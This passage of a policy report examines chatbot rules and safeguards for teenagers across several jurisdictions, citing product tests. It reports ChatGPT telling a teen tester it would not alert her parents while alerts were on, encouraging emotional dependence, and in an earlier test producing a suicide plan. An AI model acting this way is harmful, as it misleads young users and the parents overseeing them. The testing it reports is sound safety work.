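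### California, New York and Utah

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some characters in video games and certain voice assistants. My AI probably fits the definition, because it remembers users and presents itself as a virtual friend. Meta could argue that its assistant doesn't, but "capable of" is broad, and teenagers do ask Meta AI about personal problems.

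As first enacted, SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

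When a company knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI. By default, the company must remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing the user sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

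The three-hour reminder is aimed at long sessions. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion bot for 40 minutes every night would spend almost five hours a week with it without reaching the three-hour mark. The word "knows" also matters, because a company may not know that a child who gave a false birth date is a minor. California tightened its rules on chatbots for children in September 2026, when they were less than a year old.

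New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to users of all ages. It also requires a response to signs of suicidal thoughts, along with recurring reminders that the user is talking to a program that can't feel human emotion. The state's law of October 2026 goes further and targets features such as a chatbot that poses as a minor's friend. This addresses attachment more directly than a rule about sexual content does, though a court may have to decide when a chatbot's friendly manner counts as posing as a friend.

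Few of these laws limit what a company may do with the private information a teenager tells its chatbot. One exception is Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, which restricts companies from selling or sharing what people tell mental health chatbots and from using it to target advertisements. But the law applies only to chatbots that appear to offer therapy, so it probably would not protect a teenager who told My AI about her panic attacks.

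### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In Congress, the GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check the ages of chatbot users. The difficulty would again be defining "AI companion". A narrow definition would cover apps sold as companions, which few teenagers use, while a broad one could bar 17-year-olds from ChatGPT even if they mostly use it for help with chemistry.

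In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

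The inquiry includes Snap and Meta, which place general assistants in apps that teenagers already use, so the FTC evidently isn't concerned only with apps sold as companions. The two companies' answers could be more informative than any survey, particularly if Snap had to report how often minors return to My AI. But the orders don't change how any chatbot behaves, and such inquiries can be slow. The FTC took almost four years to report on an earlier one into social media and video companies.

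### Australia's codes and the EU's AI notice

Australia regulates companion bots separately from its social media ban. The eSafety Commissioner registered industry codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. The codes require companies to stop chatbots from giving children sexual content or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Services that can produce such material must check users' ages before giving access to it. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

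Australia's codes can cover the kind of one-to-one chatbot that the UK's Online Safety Act misses, and they aren't limited to illegal content. But like the Act, they regulate what a chatbot produces. A bot that encourages a 14-year-old to starve herself would breach the codes, but a bot wouldn't breach them just because she prefers it to her friends. Britain has chosen Australia's model for its social media ban but hasn't proposed copying these codes.

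The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change that date.

My AI and Meta AI have "AI" in their names, so both companies could argue that a teenager already knows they are machines. The disclosure rule does not cover the case of a teenager who confides in My AI because she knows it is a machine. The Act's separate ban on exploiting age-related vulnerabilities might apply to a chatbot that manipulates a lonely child, but a regulator would have to show that it distorted her behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

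### How the laws compare

The table leaves out the EU guidelines on minors and the American design codes, which deal with placement or design more directly. "Self-disclosure" refers to limits on collecting or using what minors tell a chatbot. Data protection law governs this separately in the UK and the EU.

| Law or plan | Placement | Attachment | Self-disclosure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | No | No specific duty | No | Age checks for pornography, and extra protection for children on covered services |
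| UK social media ban (planned for spring 2027) | Only by removing the whole app | Only by removing the whole app | Only by removing the whole app | Under-16s barred |
| UK chatbot measures (planned) | No | Compulsory breaks | No | Sexual companion bots and sexual features limited to adults |
| California's SB 243 (as first enacted) | No | Break reminders every three hours | No | Extra duties to known minors |
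| New York's 2025 law | No | Recurring AI notices | No | Same rules for all ages |
| Utah's HB 452 | No | No | Yes, for mental health chatbots | Same rules for all ages |
| Australia's codes | No | No specific duty | No | Age checks for harmful material |
| EU AI Act's notice duty | No | Only through the AI notice | No | No age limit |

### Do bans push children towards worse chatbots?

Critics of age limits argue that children who lose access to a large, closely watched service will move to a smaller one with fewer safeguards. CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, several small developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. Such services are cheap to run and quick to build, and CMS describes them as generally far less safe. This example shows that some developers will try to serve these teenagers, but not how many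 teenagers moved.

Whether a ban does more harm than good depends on how many children switch to another chatbot and how much more harmful it is. Suppose a ban stops 100 children from using a companion bot, and 20 of them switch to an unregulated one. If all 100 were at equal risk before, total harm rises only if the new chatbot is more than five times as harmful as the old one. If 60 switch, the threshold falls to about 1.7 times.

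But children who seek out a replacement are probably not typical. They may be the most attached, or have nobody else to talk to. If the 20 who switch had suffered half of the original harm, a new chatbot only twice as harmful to them would cancel out the benefit to the other 80.

The government accepts that displacement is a risk. In its June statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded that the Online Safety Act already protects children across thousands of services, including small ones that pose risks. By then, Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines. The government also plans to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers on services outside the ban, and to have Ofcom report on how many children get around the ban.

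This answer is reasonable for a child who moves from Instagram to a smaller social network, because the Act covers both, but it is weaker for one who moves from Snapchat to a companion bot. A bot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web can still fall outside the Act, and regulations to close this gap won't reach Parliament until 2027. If the social media ban takes effect in the spring as planned, some 14-year-olds could lose My AI, for which Snap is accountable to Ofcom and the ICO, months before Ofcom gains power over the chatbots they might use instead.

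## Do the safeguards in use reduce attachment and disclosure?

The safeguards in use probably don't reduce attachment or disclosure by much. Snap, Meta and OpenAI have added many protections for teenagers since 2023, but no published test appears to show that any of them makes minors less attached to a chatbot or less willing to confide in it. The clearest improvements are in preventing harmful replies, such as sexual role-play and instructions for self-harm, but a lonely 14-year-old can still turn every night to a chatbot that refuses both.

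The table lists the risk that each safeguard could reduce if it worked as intended. The middle column matters because of the default effect.

| Safeguard | Does it start without anyone turning it on? | What it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices | Yes | Attachment |
| Break reminders | Yes | Attachment |
| Warnings about sensitive information | Yes | Disclosure |
| Parental switches and time limits | No | Use of the chatbot, and so both risks |
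| Alerts to parents | No | Harm in a crisis |
| Age limits and age prediction | Yes, if the company gets the age right | Depends on what the limit blocks |
| Rules for the chatbot's replies | Yes | Harmful replies, and attachment if the rules cover friendly talk |
| Moving or removing the chatbot | Depends on the app | Use of the chatbot, and so both risks |

### AI notices

Some lawmakers hope that people who remember they are talking to software will grow less attached to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports the most direct test of this idea. In one of its two experiments, 334 students at German universities spent about 15 minutes swapping answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. The researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand, some from people and some from a language model.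 They told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

Participants who thought their partner was an AI rated their closeness to it at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who thought it was human, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by about 1.0 point during conversations with a supposed AI, compared with 1.2 points with a supposed human. People also wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI, but their messages were just as personal, judging by how often they used words about themselves, their feelings and other people.

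A notice in Snapchat would probably have even less effect. The experiment compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who believed they were talking to a person, and few teenagers who open a chatbot named My AI believe it is a person. The experiment also excluded anyone with mental health problems, who might react differently.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues may not show that notices reduce attachment. Children aged 11 to 15 felt much less close to a mechanical chatbot than to a friend-like one, but the mechanical chatbot states only once that AI has no feelings. It is also impersonal in the rest of the conversation, for example citing research where the friend-like one promises to have the student's back. Most of the effect could come from this cooler tone, and putting a notice above a warm chatbot would not change how the chatbot talks.

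Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could backfire, two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argue in a February 2026 opinion article, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't judge or tease them, so a reminder might encourage them to confide more and then to feel closer to it. Someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them may also feel lonelier when told it isn't a person. At the extreme, the researchers fear, a user might want to die in order to "join" the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before suicide.

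This argument draws on other research, and nobody has yet tested it by sending reminders to distressed teenagers. The first point is well supported. The second fits what some young people say about confiding in bots, but the German experiment found no sign that an AI label made people either more or less open. The third is plausible enough to affect how companies word and time their notices. The researchers would keep reminders but want studies of when to send them, when to pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), how best to phrase them.

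*When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a paper on companion bots, similarly argues that rules built mainly on reminders may rest on flawed assumptions about young users. It argues that companies should have to show, through repeated tests, that their chatbots recognise a crisis and respond well. This requirement would make the chatbots safer in an emergency, but it is not aimed at preventing attachment.

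Notices make the most sense for the youngest users. Kim and colleagues cite research in which children under 15 sometimes described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. A 10-year-old may not know whether My AI minds being ignored, and should be told that it doesn't.

### Break reminders

OpenAI's reminders rarely appear. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes the most detailed independent test of ChatGPT's teen mode, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for 13 to 17-year-olds.

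Across nearly 2,000 prompts in the new mode, the institute's testers saw two break reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages that took about an hour and a half. Testers who spread close to 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could use the chatbot all evening without seeing one.

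Even a reminder that counted total time would miss the common pattern of short, regular use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults who chatted for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday became more attached to warm chatbots than to cold ones. A girl who writes to a chatbot for ten minutes before bed every night may be forming a habit that no limit on session length would detect.

Break reminders could still help someone who loses track of time. The institute counted how often reminders appeared but not whether teenagers stopped after seeing one, so their effect is unknown. A spokesperson for one chatbot maker nonetheless listed break reminders, crisis hotlines and parental notifications among the "comprehensive safeguards" that an earlier critical test had overlooked (Education Week, 2025).

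### Warnings about sensitive information

Snap accidentally created the conditions for a good test of these warnings in December 2023, when it restored My AI's missing warning on iPhones four days earlier than on Android phones. Teenagers who first opened My AI in those four days saw the warning only if they had an iPhone.

Snap could have compared how often iPhone and Android users mentioned their health, family or address, after allowing for any difference between the two groups in the weeks before the warning disappeared. It could also have compared users who joined just before the warning disappeared with those who joined just after. The ICO accepted the restored warning as one of Snap's protections but did not mention either comparison in its decision.

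There is little reason to expect a warning shown before the first message to have a large effect. A teenager sees it when she has nothing sensitive to share, perhaps because she is asking for a joke. She may have forgotten it months later, when she wants to write about a panic attack. A warning that appeared as she was typing something sensitive would be better timed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has a "check before sharing" message. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that a BBC article described one, but the institute's testers could not trigger it by entering personal details into teen accounts and found no official description of it. OpenAI does list a reminder before some image uploads.

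Companies can also protect teenagers who have confided in a chatbot by keeping and using less of what they write. OpenAI's teen mode has the same data defaults as its adult mode. According to the institute, OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out, and a later deletion request affects only future training. New teen accounts also had memory and personalised advertising settings switched on, although testers saw no advertisements. OpenAI says in its help pages that it won't show advertisements to teenagers, but the institute found no such promise in OpenAI's legal documents.

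Changing these defaults would make confiding in a chatbot less risky, though it wouldn't make anyone confide less. Reducing the risk may be the more realistic goal, since neither an AI label nor a colder style has done much to stop adults from confiding.

### Parental controls

Parents have to turn these controls on, and few seem to. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's through Family Centre. Even if all of those parents had switched off My AI's replies, the other 98% of teenagers would still have had a working chatbot. The share of linked accounts may have grown since then.

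There is no public figure for the number of linked accounts at OpenAI. When the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky listed that number among the things the company had yet to reveal, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They also wrote, drawing on experience with social media, that most families don't understand parental controls or don't adopt them.

People tend to keep default settings, so a chatbot stays at the top of the screen and parental controls stay off. A parent willing to turn off My AI has to hear about Family Centre, install Snapchat, persuade a teenager to accept the link, and then find the switch. Some parents give up at each step. If the chatbot were off by default, only the families that wanted it would have to make this much effort.

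The families who link their accounts are probably not those whose children need it most. The friend-like chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment appealed most to children with weaker family relationships. A teenager who confides in software because nobody at home listens is less likely to have a parent who manages her settings. The institute also found that ChatGPT lets teenagers refuse to link their accounts, or unlink them at any time.

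What a control does when it is on varies a great deal:

- Snap's switch ends any confiding in My AI, but the teenager can open ChatGPT instead.
- Meta lets parents see the topics their teenager has discussed with its assistant. That may lead to a useful conversation at home, or it may teach the teenager to take private matters elsewhere.
- OpenAI's Quiet Hours block ChatGPT during times a parent chooses. The testers found only one way around the block, which was to change the time zone on the device.

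Quiet Hours looks the most promising of the three for attachment, because it can prevent late-night conversations without taking the chatbot away. Study Hours, OpenAI's other scheduled setting, is much weaker. It is meant to make ChatGPT guide students instead of giving them answers, but a teenager can bypass it by deleting one word from the message box.

The companies' best argument for leaving these decisions to parents is that families differ. A rule that suits a withdrawn 13-year-old may insult a 17-year-old who uses the chatbot for chemistry, and a parent can tell more easily than Snap which kind of child they have. This is a good reason to offer controls, but it doesn't justify having the chatbot on in families that never look at them.

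### Alerts to parents

OpenAI notifies a linked parent when its systems detect a possible crisis in a teenager's chats. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute's testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. They posed as four teenagers aged 13 to 17 and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived.

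OpenAI then explained that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that. The institute replied that others had been linked for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. Fowler (2026), who writes for the institute, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts failed "well beyond that window". It is hard to tell how bad the result is without knowing how many accounts had been linked for long enough.

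In its longer tests, which ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first message that should have caused concern. The two after the launch came within an hour. The institute infers that the system responds to a history of worrying chats rather than to a single severe message. That would be a serious flaw, since a teenager may mention suicide only once, but four alerts are weak evidence of how the system works.

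A faster response is technically possible. The institute reports that in its tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But those apps aren't all safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and rates one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

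Alerts to parents can save a life, but they aren't designed to reduce attachment, and their effect on disclosure depends on whether teenagers know about them. In one test, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were turned on for the account. A teenager who believes this may reveal more than she otherwise would, and she would have good reason to feel betrayed when her parents receive an alert.

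### Age limits and age prediction

Character.AI went furthest when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. For minors who gave their true age, this removed the main activity on the service that could lead to attachment. But it affected few teenagers, because Character.AI had far fewer teenage users than ChatGPT.

Nobody appears to have measured whether users who lost access became less attached to chatbots in general or switched to other services. Small services appeared for these users, which suggests that some did switch.

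Losing access to a chatbot may also cause distress. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, found that about a fifth of the posts concerned emotional attachment, and some described intense grief when a chatbot became inaccessible. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes a user who had "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable". Neither study measured the effect of the ban, and people who post about these experiences are probably more attached than most users. But the accounts suggest that a company closing a service to minors should warn them well in advance and point them to people who can help.

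Meta has taken a narrower step, closing its AI characters to under-18s on Instagram and Messenger but leaving them the general assistant. The characters had names and personalities, so removing them probably makes attachment less likely. But teenagers can still confide in the assistant in the same app, and Meta has released no figures on whether they moved to it from the characters.

Every age limit depends on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI estimates this from the user's stated age, the account's age, when the user is active and what they discuss. The institute tested the system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and finally wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen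 mode.

A system that relies on patterns of use may need more than a week to work, but a child can get attached to a chatbot, or tell it a great deal, in that time. An explicit statement of age should also count for more than patterns of use.

OpenAI may be cautious because it would otherwise restrict many adults. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to minors. A system that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would move 400 minors to the teen mode, along with 475 adults who would then have to prove their age. A company can avoid annoying adults by requiring stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more minors. OpenAI has released no error rates that would show how it balanced these two errors. The institute complains that no such data exist for any feature of the teen mode.

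These systems seem to help younger children less. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that 84% of British children aged 8 to 12 had used YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat within a month, although all five set a minimum age of 13. The figure includes some children who used YouTube legitimately under a parent's supervision, because Ofcom couldn't separate them out. Ofcom wasn't convinced that Snap, Meta and TikTok's plans would keep under-13s out.

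Snap promised Ofcom that it would introduce "highly effective" age checks for all its UK users over the summer of 2026. The checks were meant to keep strangers from contacting children, but better age data would also help My AI identify minors more reliably.

Knowing a user's age helps only if the chatbot's teenage version is better for teenagers. The institute noticed no meaningful difference between replies to 13-year-olds and replies to 17-year-olds, and many of ChatGPT's friendly replies in teen mode were the same as before teen mode launched.

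### How the chatbots behave with teenagers

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and August 2026, so it could repeat the same prompts after the teen mode launched. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

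| ChatGPT's response | Before the teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | Nearly all | 13% |
| Ended on a question | 28% | 2% |

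The ten-point falls are probably too large to be chance with this many prompts, but the drop from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% after it. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

The teen mode may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model during the same weeks. It also didn't check how closely its scorers agreed with each other. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute states that its funders include makers of some of the products it rates, but that it alone controls the results.

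The results on harmful content were much better. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play every time and generally wouldn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. In an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, described in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, ChatGPT produced a suicide plan within 65 minutes for an account set up as a 13-year-old's. The two tests used different prompts, so they don't measure an improvement, but they suggest that ChatGPT has become harder to misuse in this way.

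OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings or encouraging emotional dependence. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and found that most of the answers were effectively identical before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It declined to return a tester's crush but offered to keep chatting as friends and included a blue heart.

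When a tester described a risk from another person, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's closeness to ChatGPT. This looks fixable, since ChatGPT already gives the right advice about risks from other people.

The institute doesn't give a pass rate for friendly language, so its examples show that the problem persists but not how common it is. Some of its objections seem strict. A chatbot that says "that sounds upsetting" to a 13-year-old isn't obviously harmful, and one that never said such things might be very unpleasant to talk to.

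Torney and Radesky point out that the teen mode also lets teenagers choose how friendly, warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. OpenAI says this makes the tool feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, warmth increased attachment. The institute didn't test these settings.

In teen mode, ChatGPT now rarely asks questions when a teenager is in difficulty, though it used to ask them in nearly every reply. Teenagers may reveal less as a result. But the missing questions included whether the teenager felt faint or had taken anything, which a doctor would want to know. ChatGPT also kept inviting the teenager to continue, for example by offering to talk more about what she was noticing. OpenAI would have done better to keep the safety questions and drop the invitations.

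A similar conflict arose when a tester described hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory. The institute counts this as a safety failure, and it could be one for a teenager with psychosis, but deleting the details on request is also good privacy protection for a teenager who regrets sharing them with a company's software.

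Kirk and colleagues' trial gives clearer evidence than any product test of how much a chatbot's behaviour could affect attachment and disclosure. People who used warm chatbots scored only 2.7 points out of 100 higher on reliance, which includes acting on a chatbot's advice, than people who used cold ones. The subject of the conversation made more difference. After four weeks, people who discussed emotional topics scored 10 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and were also more comfortable sharing personal information. Steering teenagers away from emotional conversations might therefore reduce both risks more than a cooler tone would, but it would also take comfort away from those who have no one else to ask for it.

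Other tests cover more chatbots in less depth. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them, and judged all four unsafe for mental health support. The chatbots often responded well to a single clear message, but their safeguards weakened in longer conversations (Common Sense Media, 2025). A Meta spokesperson told Education Week that the test took place before important updates, and that Meta trains its AI not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders inappropriately with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. The updates and training may well have improved Meta AI's worst replies, but they don't address teenagers who are lonely without having any of these problems.

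In the 2026 benchmark *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that models from nine providers failed nearly half of the scenarios on average, across 25 categories of risk. The benchmark tests the models themselves, not the teen versions of products. A company that adds its own instructions and filters, as Snap does with My AI, could do better or worse. None of these tests included My AI.

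### Moving or removing the chatbot

No large messaging app is known to keep its chatbot off until a minor asks for it, or to let every minor remove it. Snap came closest to changing the default when it tested a version that let My AI drop out of the inbox if unused, but the company hasn't published how this affected use of the chatbot.

A better default would probably reduce use more than a parental switch that few families turn on. In the invented example used earlier, 90 of 1,000 teenagers wrote to a pinned chatbot every week, compared with 60 when it was in a menu. A parental switch used by 2% of families would stop about two of the 90. Even if moving the chatbot had only a tenth of the effect in the example, it would stop three, slightly more than the switch.

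Moving a chatbot into a menu would do little for a teenager who is already attached to it, because she would open the menu. Its advantage over a ban is that she wouldn't suddenly lose something she relies on. The move would mainly help teenagers who have never written to the chatbot, or who have tried it once and might return because it is always in view.

A new commitment from Snap and Meta could help the next time a company wants to give all its users a chatbot. In March 2026, Ofcom told the largest platforms to stop testing products on children and to assess the risks of significant changes, such as new AI tools, before launch. Snap and Meta have since agreed to notify Ofcom when they update a risk assessment because of such a change, and Ofcom can then ask to see the assessment.
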